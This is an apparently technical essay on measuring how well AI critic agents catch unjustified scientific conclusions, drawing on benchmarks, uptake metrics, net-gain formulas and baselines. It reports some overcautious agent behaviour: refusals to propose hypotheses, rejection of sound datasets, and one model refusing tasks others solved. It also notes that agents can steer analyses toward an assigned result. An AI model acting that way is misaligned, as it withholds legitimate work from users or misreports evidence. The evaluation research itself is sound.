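Each faulty item needs a clean twin that presents the same evidence with the strongest claim it supports. Because the twins' claims are all more cautious than the faulty ones, a critic could get a perfect score by flagging words such as "prevent". The test should therefore also include some clean items that make bold, well-supported claims, such as a causal claim about the participants in a large randomised trial. Some faulty items should sound cautious, as in "the survey suggests that purifiers roughly halve attacks".

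A critic should earn separate credit for detecting the fault, giving the right reason and stating the right limit on the claim. Suppose a test has 40 unjustified conclusions and 40 sound ones. The critic flags 32 of the unjustified conclusions, names the missing premise for 22 of them, and for 13 of those 22 also proposes a limited claim that matches the answer key. It scores 80% for detection, 55% for the reason and 33% for the limit. Its recall under the strict definition of a catch is also 55%. If it flags 8 of the sound conclusions as well, its false alarm rate is 20%.

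The limit a critic proposes for a conclusion can be too weak or too strong. "Purifiers probably prevent attacks" is too weak because it is still a causal claim, while "nothing is known about purifiers and asthma" is too strong because it discards a valid survey result. Evaluators need to count these mistakes separately, because otherwise a critic that always recommends the weakest possible wording would look careful while removing real findings.

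### DISCERN: data, analysis and hypotheses

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, September 2026) applies several of these ideas to agents that analyse scientific data. The benchmark has 203 tasks based on real public datasets in the life sciences, such as genetic association studies and measurements of protein stability. Eight language models each worked as an agent in a sealed programming environment.

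| Level | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Evaluations with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | 79 | Decide whether the data are fit to use, and deal with any defects | 60.8% |
| 2. Analysis | 102 | Run an analysis that may contain a confounder, a misleading tool setting or a statistical trap | 34.2% |
| 3. Hypotheses | 22 | Propose a hypothesis from a file of evidence and defend it through three rounds of criticism | 0.6% |

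The levels use different scoring rules, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the fall from 60.8% to 0.6%. The 0.6% is one perfect score in 172 eligible evaluations. In 78 of those evaluations, the agent declined to propose a hypothesis, and the rules cap the score for a well-argued refusal at 83 out of 100.

Of the 102 analysis tasks, 36 have a confounder or other problem in the data, 34 involve a tool or procedure that gives a misleading result, 8 contain a statistical trap, and 24 have no fault. The clean and faulty versions of an analysis share a prompt and reporting form, so the wording of the task doesn't reveal whether there is a problem.

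In one of the tool traps, the agent has to measure how much of a stretch of the genome carries a chemical mark that spreads over broad regions. A standard program looks for narrow peaks by default. With that setting, it runs without an error and returns a complete-looking table, but it finds 3.4 million DNA letters with the mark instead of the reference answer of 6.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both chose the broad setting and explained the trap, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 6.43 million and Opus got 28.2 million. A critic that read only Opus's explanation would have found the right method and the right warning, even though the number was badly wrong.

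An automatic grader scores each analysis on four dimensions, a language model rechecks the grades, and people settle the disagreements. The first three columns of the next table describe DISCERN and include average scores out of 100 for two of the models. The last column gives an equivalent for testing a critic.

| Dimension | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Equivalent for a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
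| Analytical correctness: are the results right? | 77 | 78 | None, because another agent produced the results |
| Issue recognition: does the agent identify the problem? | 79 | 86 | It flags the analysis and gives the right reason |
| Methodological response: does the agent use a suitable method? | 79 | 83 | It proposes a check or correction that would work |
| Result calibration: do the conclusions reflect the limits of the analysis? | 72 | 79 | It states the strongest claim that the analysis supports |

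The dimensions overlap. Analytical correctness and methodological response received identical scores in 78% of evaluations, partly because the grader used the same evidence for both.

The agents were bad at accepting sound data. Each model received eight clean datasets at the first level, and together they accepted only 19 of 64. Opus accepted five of its eight and Astra one. Eight datasets per model are too few to rank the models, but the combined results show a general problem. Astra still had the highest overall score at that level because clean datasets made up only 8 of the 79 tasks, so the overall score doesn't show how often it doubted good data.

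Some tasks contain unusual data that an agent should keep. In one, a blood sample differs sharply from the others because the patient had severe COVID-19. An agent that discards it as a technical failure removes a real biological difference. Huang and colleagues identify eight tasks in which the agent should have either not claimed a defect or admitted that the evidence was insufficient, but it diagnosed a problem in 37.5% of the evaluations of those tasks.

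On the 71 first-level tasks other than the clean controls, agents diagnosed the problem correctly and took the right action in 56.2% of evaluations. In another 21.7%, they noticed that something was wrong but identified the wrong cause. They missed the problem entirely in only 1.4%. Counting every expression of concern as a detection would give the agents a very high detection rate, but they also raised concerns about most of the clean datasets.

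At the second level, agents often recognised a problem without fully accounting for it in their conclusions. Of 425 evaluations that received full credit for recognising the problem, 126 (30%) received only half the credit for result calibration. The share was 47% for statistical traps, 34% for problems in the data and 21% for tool traps. The purifier report would show the same failure if it mentioned that owners are richer and then concluded that purifiers prevent attacks. Some of the 126 evaluations may not show this failure, because the calibration score sometimes reflects how the agent handled the analysis rather than how it worded the conclusion.

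The third level includes an example of a good objection to an unjustified conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed that one chromatin signal was overriding another at the gene DUSP4. Reviewing models pointed out that one signal had been measured over a much wider region than the other, so the data did not show that the two overlapped. DeepSeek kept the observed association, presented the mechanism as only a possibility and proposed an experiment to test the overlap.

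DISCERN tests agents that carry out analyses, not dedicated critics, so none of its scores is a critic's catch rate. An agent can avoid a trap in its own work without being able to spot the same mistake in someone else's. To test a critic, a developer would have to make several changes:

- *The input.* The critic receives another agent's finished analysis, including the data, code, log and conclusions. Every critic in the comparison gets the same analyses.
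- *The labels.* An expert records whether the analysis itself is faulty. A dataset with a confounder is not a faulty item if the first agent dealt with the confounder properly.
- *The controls.* By the sample-size formula given earlier, the test needs many more clean items than DISCERN's eight datasets per model.
- *Refusals.* A refusal counts as an abstention. Claude Fable 5, which Huang and colleagues analysed separately, answered only 108 of the 181 tasks at the first two levels and refused four that all eight other models had solved perfectly.

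The benchmark's public release includes the agents' recorded outputs and the graders' decisions, which could provide some of this material. For example, Opus's analysis with 28.2 million letters would make a good test item because its result is wrong although its explanation is right.

### Finding errors in scientific papers

Several benchmarks test whether models find errors in whole scientific papers, but few of those errors are faulty inferences. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 errors from 83 papers whose authors had acknowledged them. It includes 37 errors in equations or proofs and 27 duplicated or manipulated images, but only 4 errors in statistical reporting and 2 in experimental design. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Over four attempts, it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs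 at least once and none of the duplicated images. SPOT has so few statistical errors that o3's overall recall is almost no guide to how well it finds invalid correlations.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant an error that undermines a central claim in each of 713 copies of machine-learning papers. Each model tested could mark up to ten passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 marked the planted error in 39.1% of papers and ranked it first in 9.0%. To make the test hard, Xi and colleagues removed any error that the model that planted it could find again when told that the paper contained one. Only about 7% of GPT-5's errors passed the filters, compared with 39% of Gemini's.

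In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of the surviving errors that it had planted and then failed to find. This time it read a PDF instead of the source file and was scored more leniently, so the extra attempt may not explain the whole gain. Even so, one failed attempt is weak evidence that a critic can't find an error. GPT-5 flagged between eight and nine passages per paper on average, so roughly one in twenty of its flags matched the planted error. The other flags may have been false alarms or may have identified real flaws in the original papers, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two.

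A test in *ProReviewer* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether a critic catches unjustified conclusions. It uses 115 papers, each with one planted error that affects a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. In most of the failures, the system overlooked a numerical inconsistency or reasoned incorrectly about the direction of cause and effect. In others, it identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. A developer who scored the log instead of the review would count those errors as detected.

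These results don't establish the limit of current models. The results for o3 and GPT-5 are from 2025, and ProReviewer's 27% comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters.

Measuring false alarms on real papers is difficult because even a good paper may contain unknown errors. For SPOT, Son and colleagues count every flag that doesn't match an acknowledged error as false, and they report that additional errors seemed highly unlikely in their case studies. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) instead has a panel judge each flag that a model raises on 30 papers without planted errors, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with one prompt, and the panel judged 12 of them clearly false. Under SPOT's rule, all 131 would count as false alarms. This suggests that SPOT's 6.1% may greatly understate the share of o3's comments that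 were reasonable, though a reasonable comment doesn't necessarily identify a serious error.

The panel's results also depend on the kind of flag. Across the leading models, it judged 30% of the flags about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning to be clearly false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. The false alarm rate of a critic that checks proof steps therefore needs to be measured separately.

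These percentages are shares of flags, so they can rise even when the number of false flags falls. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's clearly false flags from 12 to 9, but it also reduced total flags from 131 to 69. The share of clearly false flags rose from 9% to 13% because the prompt mostly removed valid general comments.

Two other benchmarks measure only recall. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses a language model to plant errors, and a manual audit of a sample found that 82.5% were valid. If that share holds for the whole set, a reviewer that caught every valid error and flagged none of the invalid ones would score about 82.5%. The paper also warns that a language model may plant the kinds of error that other language models notice easily. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) uses 100 errors planted in ten empirical papers and acknowledges that nobody knows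 how closely they resemble natural ones. It proposes weighting each kind of error by its frequency in a random sample of papers. That would be a clear improvement, but it would require first finding all the errors in the sample.

### Trying to prove a claim wrong

These tests all ask a model to criticise a paper's text. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that such criticism is too weak a test for scientific claims produced with agents. When an agent writes software, running each version eliminates the bad ones, but when it analyses a fixed dataset, each new choice of method can produce another plausible story, and nothing in the process eliminates the false ones.

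They demonstrated the problem with data on vitamin D and depression from a large American health survey, which measured symptoms of depression with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. They told agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, and agent B to find no correlation. Both agents had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded.

| | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
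|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent B | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Agent B's published figures are per 1 nmol/L, and the two agents' results contradict each other less when put on the same scale. Agent A's estimate lies inside agent B's interval, so B's analysis cannot rule out the association that A found. If B's report concluded that no association exists, a critic should flag that conclusion as unjustified. The demonstration still supports the main argument, because someone who read only one report would not know that another defensible analysis suggested the opposite.

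Fa and Culjak propose that every such claim come with evidence of serious attempts to prove it wrong. An agent that can produce an analysis with little effort can also test alternative explanations with little effort, so the effort involved is no longer a good excuse for leaving the tests out. They want authors to submit analyses that reviewers can run, and reviewers to use agents that try to disprove the main claim.

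For the purifier survey, a critic could compare households with similar incomes, or check whether owners also had fewer broken arms. Purifiers can't prevent broken arms, so a similar difference there would suggest that owners lead safer or healthier lives. A critic that sees only the text can propose these tests but can't run them.

POPPER, an existing system, uses agents to automate part of this work. It designs a series of statistical tests that a hypothesis should pass and combines the results as *e-values*, measures of evidence that can be updated with each new test. Like E-valuator, it uses sequential hypothesis testing to control the error rate. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. However, it uses only existing databases and can still mistake a statistical association for evidence that a gene is regulated in a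 particular way.

Trying to prove claims wrong can also produce false alarms. A critic told to refute a claim has an incentive to keep changing the analysis until the result disappears, much like Agent B, which was told to find nothing and found nothing. Even if the critic doesn't do this, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks it runs on a claim, just as it grows with the number of claims in a report. The critic should therefore choose its checks before seeing the results and correct for the number of checks. The test set should also include sound claims, to measure how often the critic wrongly rejects them.

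A critic can catch some unjustified conclusions without a new analysis. If a trial included only children with a dust-mite allergy, a careful reader can see that it doesn't support a claim about everyone with asthma. To find out which kinds of fault a critic catches more often with access to the data, a developer can repeat the earlier comparison of full and partial records, this time varying whether the critic has the data and can run code.

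Reanalysis cannot replace missing measurements, so if the survey never recorded income, smoking or distance from busy roads, a claim can pass every available check and still be wrong. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments as well as reanalyse old data, and they expect automated laboratories to make this easier. Until someone runs such an experiment, they would treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis. The answer key for a test of critics can include credit for naming the experiment that would settle the question, such as a trial that randomly gives some households a working purifier and others an identical machine without a filter.

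## Measuring whether warnings improve the final result

A correct warning improves the final report only if the writing agent acts on it, and a false alarm can make the report worse if the agent removes a sound claim. To find out whether warnings help, a developer has to record what happens after each one, then compare the whole system with one that has no critic.

### Four systems on the same problems

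Yang and colleagues did much of this with 4,181 competition mathematics problems. They compared the pipeline of planner, executor and reviewer with the open discussion among three peers, a single agent that could retry, and a model that answered once. Every agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which also graded each submission against the official answer. All the systems except the model that answered once could submit up to three times, with a hint after each failure.

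| System | Right at first submission | Right in the end | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 |
| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 |
| Role-based pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 |

The first-submission column is closer to ordinary use, because retries depend on a grader that has the answer key, and a working system has no such grader. The benefit also depended on difficulty. The multi-agent systems beat the single agent with retries by at most about 2 points on the two easiest of the benchmark's ten levels, but by 10 to 20 points on levels 6 to 9, so a test on only easy problems would have missed most of the benefit.

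The 4-point gap between the pipeline and the discussion has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.9 points. Two other models regraded the submissions and disagreed with 4% to 6% of the original grades overall and nearly 10% on the hardest problems. The disputed grades on those problems were split almost evenly between the two systems, so grading errors probably don't explain the gap.

### What happened after each warning

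Yang and colleagues call uptake *CouplingRate*. Their other main measures are *NeglectRate*, for wrong answers that stayed unchanged, and *ReviewerGuidedRepairRate*, for correct warnings that led to a right answer.

| Measure | Role-based pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: flags that pointed to a wrong answer | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Recall: wrong answers that drew a flag | 75.4% | 87.2% |
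| NeglectRate: wrong first answers still wrong and unchanged at the end of the attempt | 48.8% | 26.2% |
| CouplingRate: correct warnings after which the next answer was different | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Answers changed after a correct warning that ended up right | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| ReviewerGuidedRepairRate: correct warnings after which the attempt ended with a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms after which the next answer was different | 19.9% | 64.8% |
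| Resistance: false alarms after which the attempt still ended with a right answer | 92.1% | 70.8% |

The repair rate is the product of the two rows above it. In the pipeline, 33.6% of correct warnings changed the answer and 15.1% of those changes succeeded, which gives 5.1%. The pipeline's reviewer was more often right when it objected, but its objections rarely led to a right answer. The executor's tendency to keep its answer also protected right answers from false alarms.

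One passage in the paper limits NeglectRate to wrong answers that the reviewer flagged, but the formula includes every wrong first answer. The pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of the wrong answers, so the executor is not responsible for all of the 48.8%.

CouplingRate counts any change of answer, even from one wrong answer to another. It also partly reflects the system's rules, since the executor can keep its answer and a peer's revision can replace the shared answer.

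One published log shows why changed answers and repaired answers need separate counts. The task was to find the largest starting value for which a certain sequence stays bounded, and the pipeline's answer was 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline submitted 1 anyway. Yang and colleagues rightly present this as a useful warning that went unheeded. However, the official answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger than the reviewer's value, so adopting that value would have counted as uptake and still produced a wrong answer.

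### Whether uptake explains the difference

The discussion may have scored higher because its agents acted on criticism. Yang and colleagues favour this explanation, though they describe their evidence as directional rather than causal. They tested the explanation by changing how the reviewer's comments reached the executor.

In one variant, the executor had to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's point. Uptake fell from 33.6% to between 17.5% and 20% (the paper gives both figures), and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the new instruction with a sentence, without changing its answer. Uptake and accuracy fell together, which fits the explanation.

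Another variant placed the comments in the executor's working context, beside the current answer. Final accuracy rose to 86.3%, but uptake fell to 22.7% or 24.7% (the paper again gives different figures in different places). NeglectRate also worsened, rising from 48.8% to 69.8%, and the repair rate fell from 5.1% to 4.4%.

This can happen because each variant produces its own set of wrong answers for the reviewer to flag. If a variant solves the easier problems before they reach the reviewer, the wrong answers that remain are harder to repair. Uptake rates from two variants are therefore strictly comparable only if both start from the same wrong answers.

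The net effect of the whole review loop also differed less between the two systems than uptake did. Right answers gained minus right answers lost came to 5.8 points per attempt in the pipeline and 6.7 in the discussion. These results imply that about 64% of the pipeline's first answers were wrong, compared with 41% of the discussion's. Retries on hard problems push both shares up, probably more so in the pipeline, but the discussion seems to have started from better answers. Before the formal review begins, its three peers can each propose an answer with a confidence rating, and the group chooses among them.

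The strongest evidence that uptake is not the whole explanation comes from a smaller replication on 835 of the problems, with agents based on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The discussion again had far higher uptake than the pipeline (74.2% compared with 9.2%) and a far higher repair rate (17.4% compared with 0.9%). But the pipeline finished with 65.6% of the problems right, while the discussion finished with 58.7%, below the 60.5% of a single agent with retries. At the first submission, the discussion scored 38.3%, compared with 42.6% for one unaided answer. The discussion agents changed their answers readily and may have abandoned right ones as well as wrong ones.

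Uptake therefore helps diagnose where a critic's contribution gets lost, but it's a poor target because a developer could raise it to 100% by making the generator act on every warning, including false ones.

### Calculating the net gain

A critic's effect on accuracy is the share of answers that its warnings repair minus the share that they break:

net gain = w × r × u × s − (1 − w) × f × a × b

In the first part, w is the share of answers that are wrong before checking, r is recall, u is uptake, and s is the share of changed answers that end up right. In the second part, f is the false alarm rate, a is the share of false alarms that the generator acts on, and b is the share of those that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

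The next table shows what happens to 1,000 answers in each system. The shares of flagged answers that change are from Yang and colleagues. The other inputs are hypothetical: 30% of answers are wrong, recall is 80%, the false alarm rate is 10%, half of the changes to wrong answers correct them, and 80% of the changes to right answers make them wrong.

| | Role-based pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
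| Wrong answers flagged (80% of 300) | 240 | 240 |
| Changed after the flag | 81 | 224 |
| Repaired | 40 | 112 |
| Right answers flagged (10% of 700) | 70 | 70 |
| Changed after the flag | 14 | 45 |
| Broken | 11 | 36 |
| **Net gain** | **+29** | **+76** |

Accuracy therefore rises by 2.9 points in the pipeline and 7.6 points in the discussion. The published resistance figures already combine a and b. A resistance of 92.1% means 7.9% of false alarms ended in a wrong answer, so multiplying 7.9% by 80% would discount the damage twice.

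The result depends heavily on the hypothetical inputs. The published counts imply false alarm rates of about 22% for the pipeline's reviewer and 51% for the peers in the discussion, both far above the 10% in the example. The next table replaces the hypothetical values in stages.

| Measured inputs, still with 300 of 1,000 answers wrong | Role-based pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of answers that change | +29 | +76 |
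| Those, plus repairs and breakages after a flag | +7 | +48 |
| Those, plus recall and false alarms | −1 | −30 |

With all the measured rates in the formula, the pipeline's reviewer makes almost no difference and the discussion does harm. In the study, a larger share of the answers under review were wrong, about 64% in the pipeline and 52% in the discussion. At those shares, the formula gives a gain per review of just under 2 points for the pipeline and about 5.6 points for the discussion. The formula counts only changes linked to a flag, which partly explains why these gains are lower than those for the whole review loop.

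Criticism improves the final result only when more than about 31% of answers are wrong in the pipeline, or 38% in the discussion. Below those rates, false alarms do more damage than correct warnings repair. These thresholds are rough, because the false alarm rate would probably change on easier problems. Even so, a critic that helped a weak generator can harm a better one, so a developer who upgrades the generator should measure the critic's effect again.

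The formula also helps to decide what to improve. Because the first part is a product, the smallest factor usually leaves the most room for improvement. In the pipeline, improving the reviewer's detection would help least, since even perfect recall would increase the number of repairs by only a third. Perfect uptake would roughly triple the number of repairs if the extra changes succeeded as often, and doubling the success rate of changes would double it.

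The formula leaves out damage beyond the answer under review, such as when a mistaken critique enters shared memory and later agents treat it as fact.

### What perfect detection would add

Researchers measured critique and correction separately before multi-agent pipelines became common. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 language models on about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, common sense, coding and other kinds of reasoning. It scored each model's ability to answer questions, identify wrong answers and correct them. The scores did not always rise together. With examples in the prompt, the chat version of LLaMA-2 70B was better than Mixtral 8x7B Instruct at identifying wrong answers (an F1 of 60% against 54%) but had fewer right answers after correction (45% against 51%).

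The study includes an *oracle* condition, in which a model corrects only the answers that are wrong. This removes the risk of making right answers wrong and shows how much the final result could improve with better error detection.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before any correction | 48.4% |
| After critique and correction, averaged over 15 models | 46.5% |
| After correction of wrong answers only | 55.1% |

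On average, criticism made the answers slightly worse, but protecting the right answers turned the loss into a gain. Even in the oracle condition, the models repaired only about 13% of the wrong answers, so better detection alone would have done little for most wrong answers.

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, reached 70.0% accuracy by correcting the earlier answers, or 74.8% with the oracle. It scored 74.3% when it answered the questions itself without seeing those answers. Asking it to start again would therefore have worked better than asking it to criticise and correct, unless someone already knew which answers were wrong. These models are all old now, so the percentages are out of date, but any evaluation of a critic can include the same comparisons with oracle-guided correction and with answering from scratch.

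### Isolating the critic's contribution

A system with a critic usually gets more attempts and more compute than one without, and either could improve the result. A *matched baseline* gives the system without the critic the same resources.

The single agent in Yang and colleagues' study had the same number of submissions as the multi-agent systems but far fewer tokens. The pipeline's token budget for one problem would have covered about eight single-agent runs, and the discussion's would have covered about thirteen. The study has no baseline that uses these tokens to generate extra answers and take a vote.

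Majority voting can be hard to beat. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. The majority of three independent answers is then right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and the majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. In the worked example, open discussion raised accuracy from 70% to 77.6%, slightly less than three independent votes would. Real answers from one model share many errors, so voting gains less than this calculation suggests, and measuring the actual gain requires running the vote.

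Long reports are harder to vote on because no two are the same. A developer can instead compare individual claims across several drafts, or let the original agent use the extra budget to run more searches.

Other versions of the system can show which part of the critic's work matters.

| Version | What the generator receives | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Nothing | The starting point |
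| Second look | A request to check every draft again | The value of another attempt |
| Placebo critic | Generic warnings on randomly chosen drafts, as many as the real critic gives | The effect of receiving a warning at all |
| Flags only | The critic's real flags, each with the same generic warning | The value of knowing which drafts to revise |
| Full critic | The real flags and reasons | The value of the reasons |
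| Oracle | Flags on the drafts that the answer key marks as wrong | The most that better detection could add |

The placebo's warnings have to be believable. A comment copied from another problem would be obviously irrelevant, so the generator might ignore it. A generic warning such as "This answer may contain a reasoning error; check it again" fits any draft.

Suppose the generator gets 700 of 1,000 answers right by itself, 735 after a second look and 776 with the full critic. The full critic setup gets 76 more answers right than the generator by itself, but 35 of those come from the second look, so the critic itself contributes 41.

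All versions of the system should start from the same drafts if possible. The developer runs the generator once, saves each draft, and continues from separate copies. If each version generates its own drafts, a lucky set of first answers can be mistaken for the effect of a good critic. Sharing drafts also makes uptake comparable across versions.

### Paired tests and a medical critic

The earlier comparison of two critics used McNemar's test, counting only the errors that one critic caught and the other missed. The same test can compare two versions of a whole system.

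Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) used it in this way in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. A physician agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. They ran each of 551 hospital cases twice, with and without the history that the simulated patient relied on. Removing the history left the outcome the same in 417 cases, improved it in 11 and worsened it in 123. If the history made no difference, each of the 134 changed cases would be equally likely to improve or worsen, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

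Zhang and colleagues also tested a critic agent based on MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Before submitting a diagnosis, the physician agent could send the critic its list of possible diseases. The critic replied with weaknesses in the reasoning and dangerous alternative diagnoses to consider. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it.

The difference is about seven cases, which is not good evidence of harm. If the critic had fixed 15 cases and spoiled 22, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. But the critic showed no overall benefit to justify adding it, and the researchers used the version without it for the rest of their work.

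The high starting accuracy may explain the result. Because 88% of the diagnoses were already right, there were more than seven right diagnoses that a false alarm could spoil for every wrong one that the critic could fix. The critic seemed to do better on pneumonia, which all the models diagnosed least accurately. This fits the net-gain formula, but one exception among seven diseases could also be due to chance.

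The physician agent could also decide not to consult the critic, so the comparison measures the effect of having a critic available. If the agent consulted it in only a tenth of cases, even excellent advice would barely change overall accuracy. An evaluation of an optional critic should therefore report how often the generator asked for advice and what changed afterwards.

Repeated runs were more useful for finding errors. Zhang and colleagues ran each case five times and measured how similar the diagnoses were. At one threshold, 279 of the 551 cases varied enough to go to a doctor for review. These included 49 of the 52 wrong diagnoses, a recall of 94%, but also 230 of the 499 right ones, a false alarm rate of 46%. The check used about five times as many tokens as a single run. It's a reasonable baseline for any critic that selects cases for human review, though it can't correct a diagnosis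 by itself.

### A verifier that checks while the agent works

A verifier that runs tests can give the generator a counterexample, which is more useful than an opinion. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the generator submits claims as it works. Other agents turn each claim into checks, run them and review the evidence. If a check disproves a claim, the generator receives the counterexample before it finishes. A claim counts as verified only if evidence supports it, so a crash or a missing tool never produces a pass.

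Sun and colleagues ran the same agent with and without this verifier on three benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna played every role.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier | Solved only with | Solved only without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 | 0.052 |
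| CyberGym (security flaws, subset) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 | 0.057 |

The p-values come from applying McNemar's test to the published counts. No single benchmark is conclusive, but if the verifier made no difference, a pooled split at least as uneven as 30 to 9 would occur in about one in 1,000 comparisons. This is fairly strong evidence that the complete system solves more tasks.

This result is weaker evidence that the checking itself caused the gain, because the system with the verifier took about ten times as long. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, that system also sent the agent back to work up to three times per final claim if the agent tried to stop without a verified result, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. CyberGym is a fairer comparison because nothing forced the agent to continue and both versions had a two-hour limit, but the verifier still used additional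 computing. Sun and colleagues leave baselines with equal computing to future work.

The verifier may have caused the failures on the nine tasks that were solved only without it, or they may have happened by chance, since each version attempted each task only once. Running the agent without the verifier twice would show how often its results change by chance.

One FrontierMath problem provides direct evidence of a repair. Both versions first reached the same wrong value, which differs from the right one by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a normal numerical check to detect. The verifier proved analytically that the value was wrong, and the agent then found the right one. Unlike a difference in pass rates, a record like this can show that the verifier caught a particular error and that the agent acted on the warning and corrected it.

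A verifier can also improve the result without repair, by choosing among finished attempts. On 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with five recorded runs that included both successes and failures, a new verifier system received credit on 30. A verifier that used the same model but only scored the written record chose correctly on 24. However, the new system received credit even when a successful run only tied for the highest rank. Under that rule, a verifier that ranked all five runs equally would get full credit on every task. A fairer rule would give half a point when one of two tied runs is successful.

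### The cost of each additional correct result

A gain in accuracy is easier to judge alongside its price:

cost per additional correct result = (cost with the critic − cost without it) / (correct results with the critic − correct results without it)

The number of tokens used per additional solved problem depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with a single answer, Yang and colleagues' pipeline uses 1.34 million tokens, and open discussion uses 1.84 million. Compared with the single agent that could retry, both use about 5.5 million, because retrying alone had already solved many of the extra problems, at 135,000 tokens each.

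Either system is worthwhile only if an additional correct answer is worth more than the 5.5 million tokens needed to produce it. That could be true for a calculation that determines the design of an expensive experiment, but it's unlikely for a routine query.

These systems use grader checks as well as tokens. The pipeline used the grader 2.19 times per problem, the single agent 1.69 times and the discussion 1.35 times. Grading took little effort here, but in other work the equivalent might be a laboratory test or an hour of an expert's time. Yang and colleagues calculate that the discussion starts to use fewer total resources per solved problem than the pipeline when each check takes as many resources as about 210,000 tokens. For the discussion to use fewer than the single agent, that figure must reach about 990,000 tokens.

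With the verifier that Sun and colleagues tested, the agent solved 21 more of the 149 tasks than it did without it. If the verifier multiplied the running time by ten on every task, each additional solution took roughly as much time as 64 runs of the plain agent. Those 64 runs would also have solved some of the tasks the plain agent missed, but choosing which runs to keep would require a verifier, a vote or an answer key.

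## Measuring several critics together

A developer who wants fewer missed errors in the purifier reports might add a second critic. Suppose each critic catches 80% of errors when tested alone. The second will also catch 80% of the errors missed by the first if their misses are unrelated, but fewer if both critics find the same errors difficult.

### Recall on the errors that remain

A critic's *recall on remaining errors* is the share it catches of the errors that every earlier check missed. It depends on the *correlation of misses*, which is 0 if two critics' misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The next table shows what happens to 100 errors when critics A and B each miss 20 of them.

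| | Misses unrelated | Misses correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both critics catch the error | 64 | 72 |
| Only A catches it | 16 | 8 |
| Only B catches it | 16 | 8 |
| Both miss it | 4 | 12 |
| **B's recall on the 20 errors that A missed** | **80%** | **40%** |

If the critics miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

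With both shares at 20% and ρ at 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. B's average recall is 80% in both columns, so the developer can't use it to tell which situation they are in.

A weaker critic can therefore be a better addition. Suppose critic C catches only 60% of errors, but its misses are unrelated to A's. C would catch 12 of the 20 errors that A missed, compared with 8 for B when B's misses are correlated with A's.

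The generator can also act as an earlier check. If it rereads its draft and fixes the errors it finds, the critic receives only the errors the generator missed. A critic that runs on the same model may miss them too. Errors planted by another model or a person won't reveal this problem, so the test set also needs errors that the generator made itself.

Measuring recall on remaining errors takes a large test set, because critic A catches most of the known errors. If recall on the remaining errors is 40%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points requires about 92 of them. If A misses 20% of the known errors, the developer needs to start with about 460. Shared misses also distort the two-reviewer estimate of unseen errors described earlier.

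### Any flag, a majority or every critic

A system with several critics needs a rule for combining their verdicts. If one flag is enough to send a claim back, two critics that each independently flag 10% of sound claims will together flag 19% of them (1 − 0.9²). In the earlier batch of 1,000 claims, 50 of them faulty, the second critic adds 8 catches and about 86 false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the extra catches don't quite make up for the extra false alarms. If the critics' misses have a correlation of 0.5 but their false alarms remain independent, the second critic adds only 4 catches and just as many false alarms as before.

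The next table compares three rules for three critics, each with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate. In the correlated columns, the critics all give the same verdict on a random half of the items and judge the other half independently, so the correlation between any two critics is 0.5.

| Send a claim back if | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
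|---|---|---|---|---|
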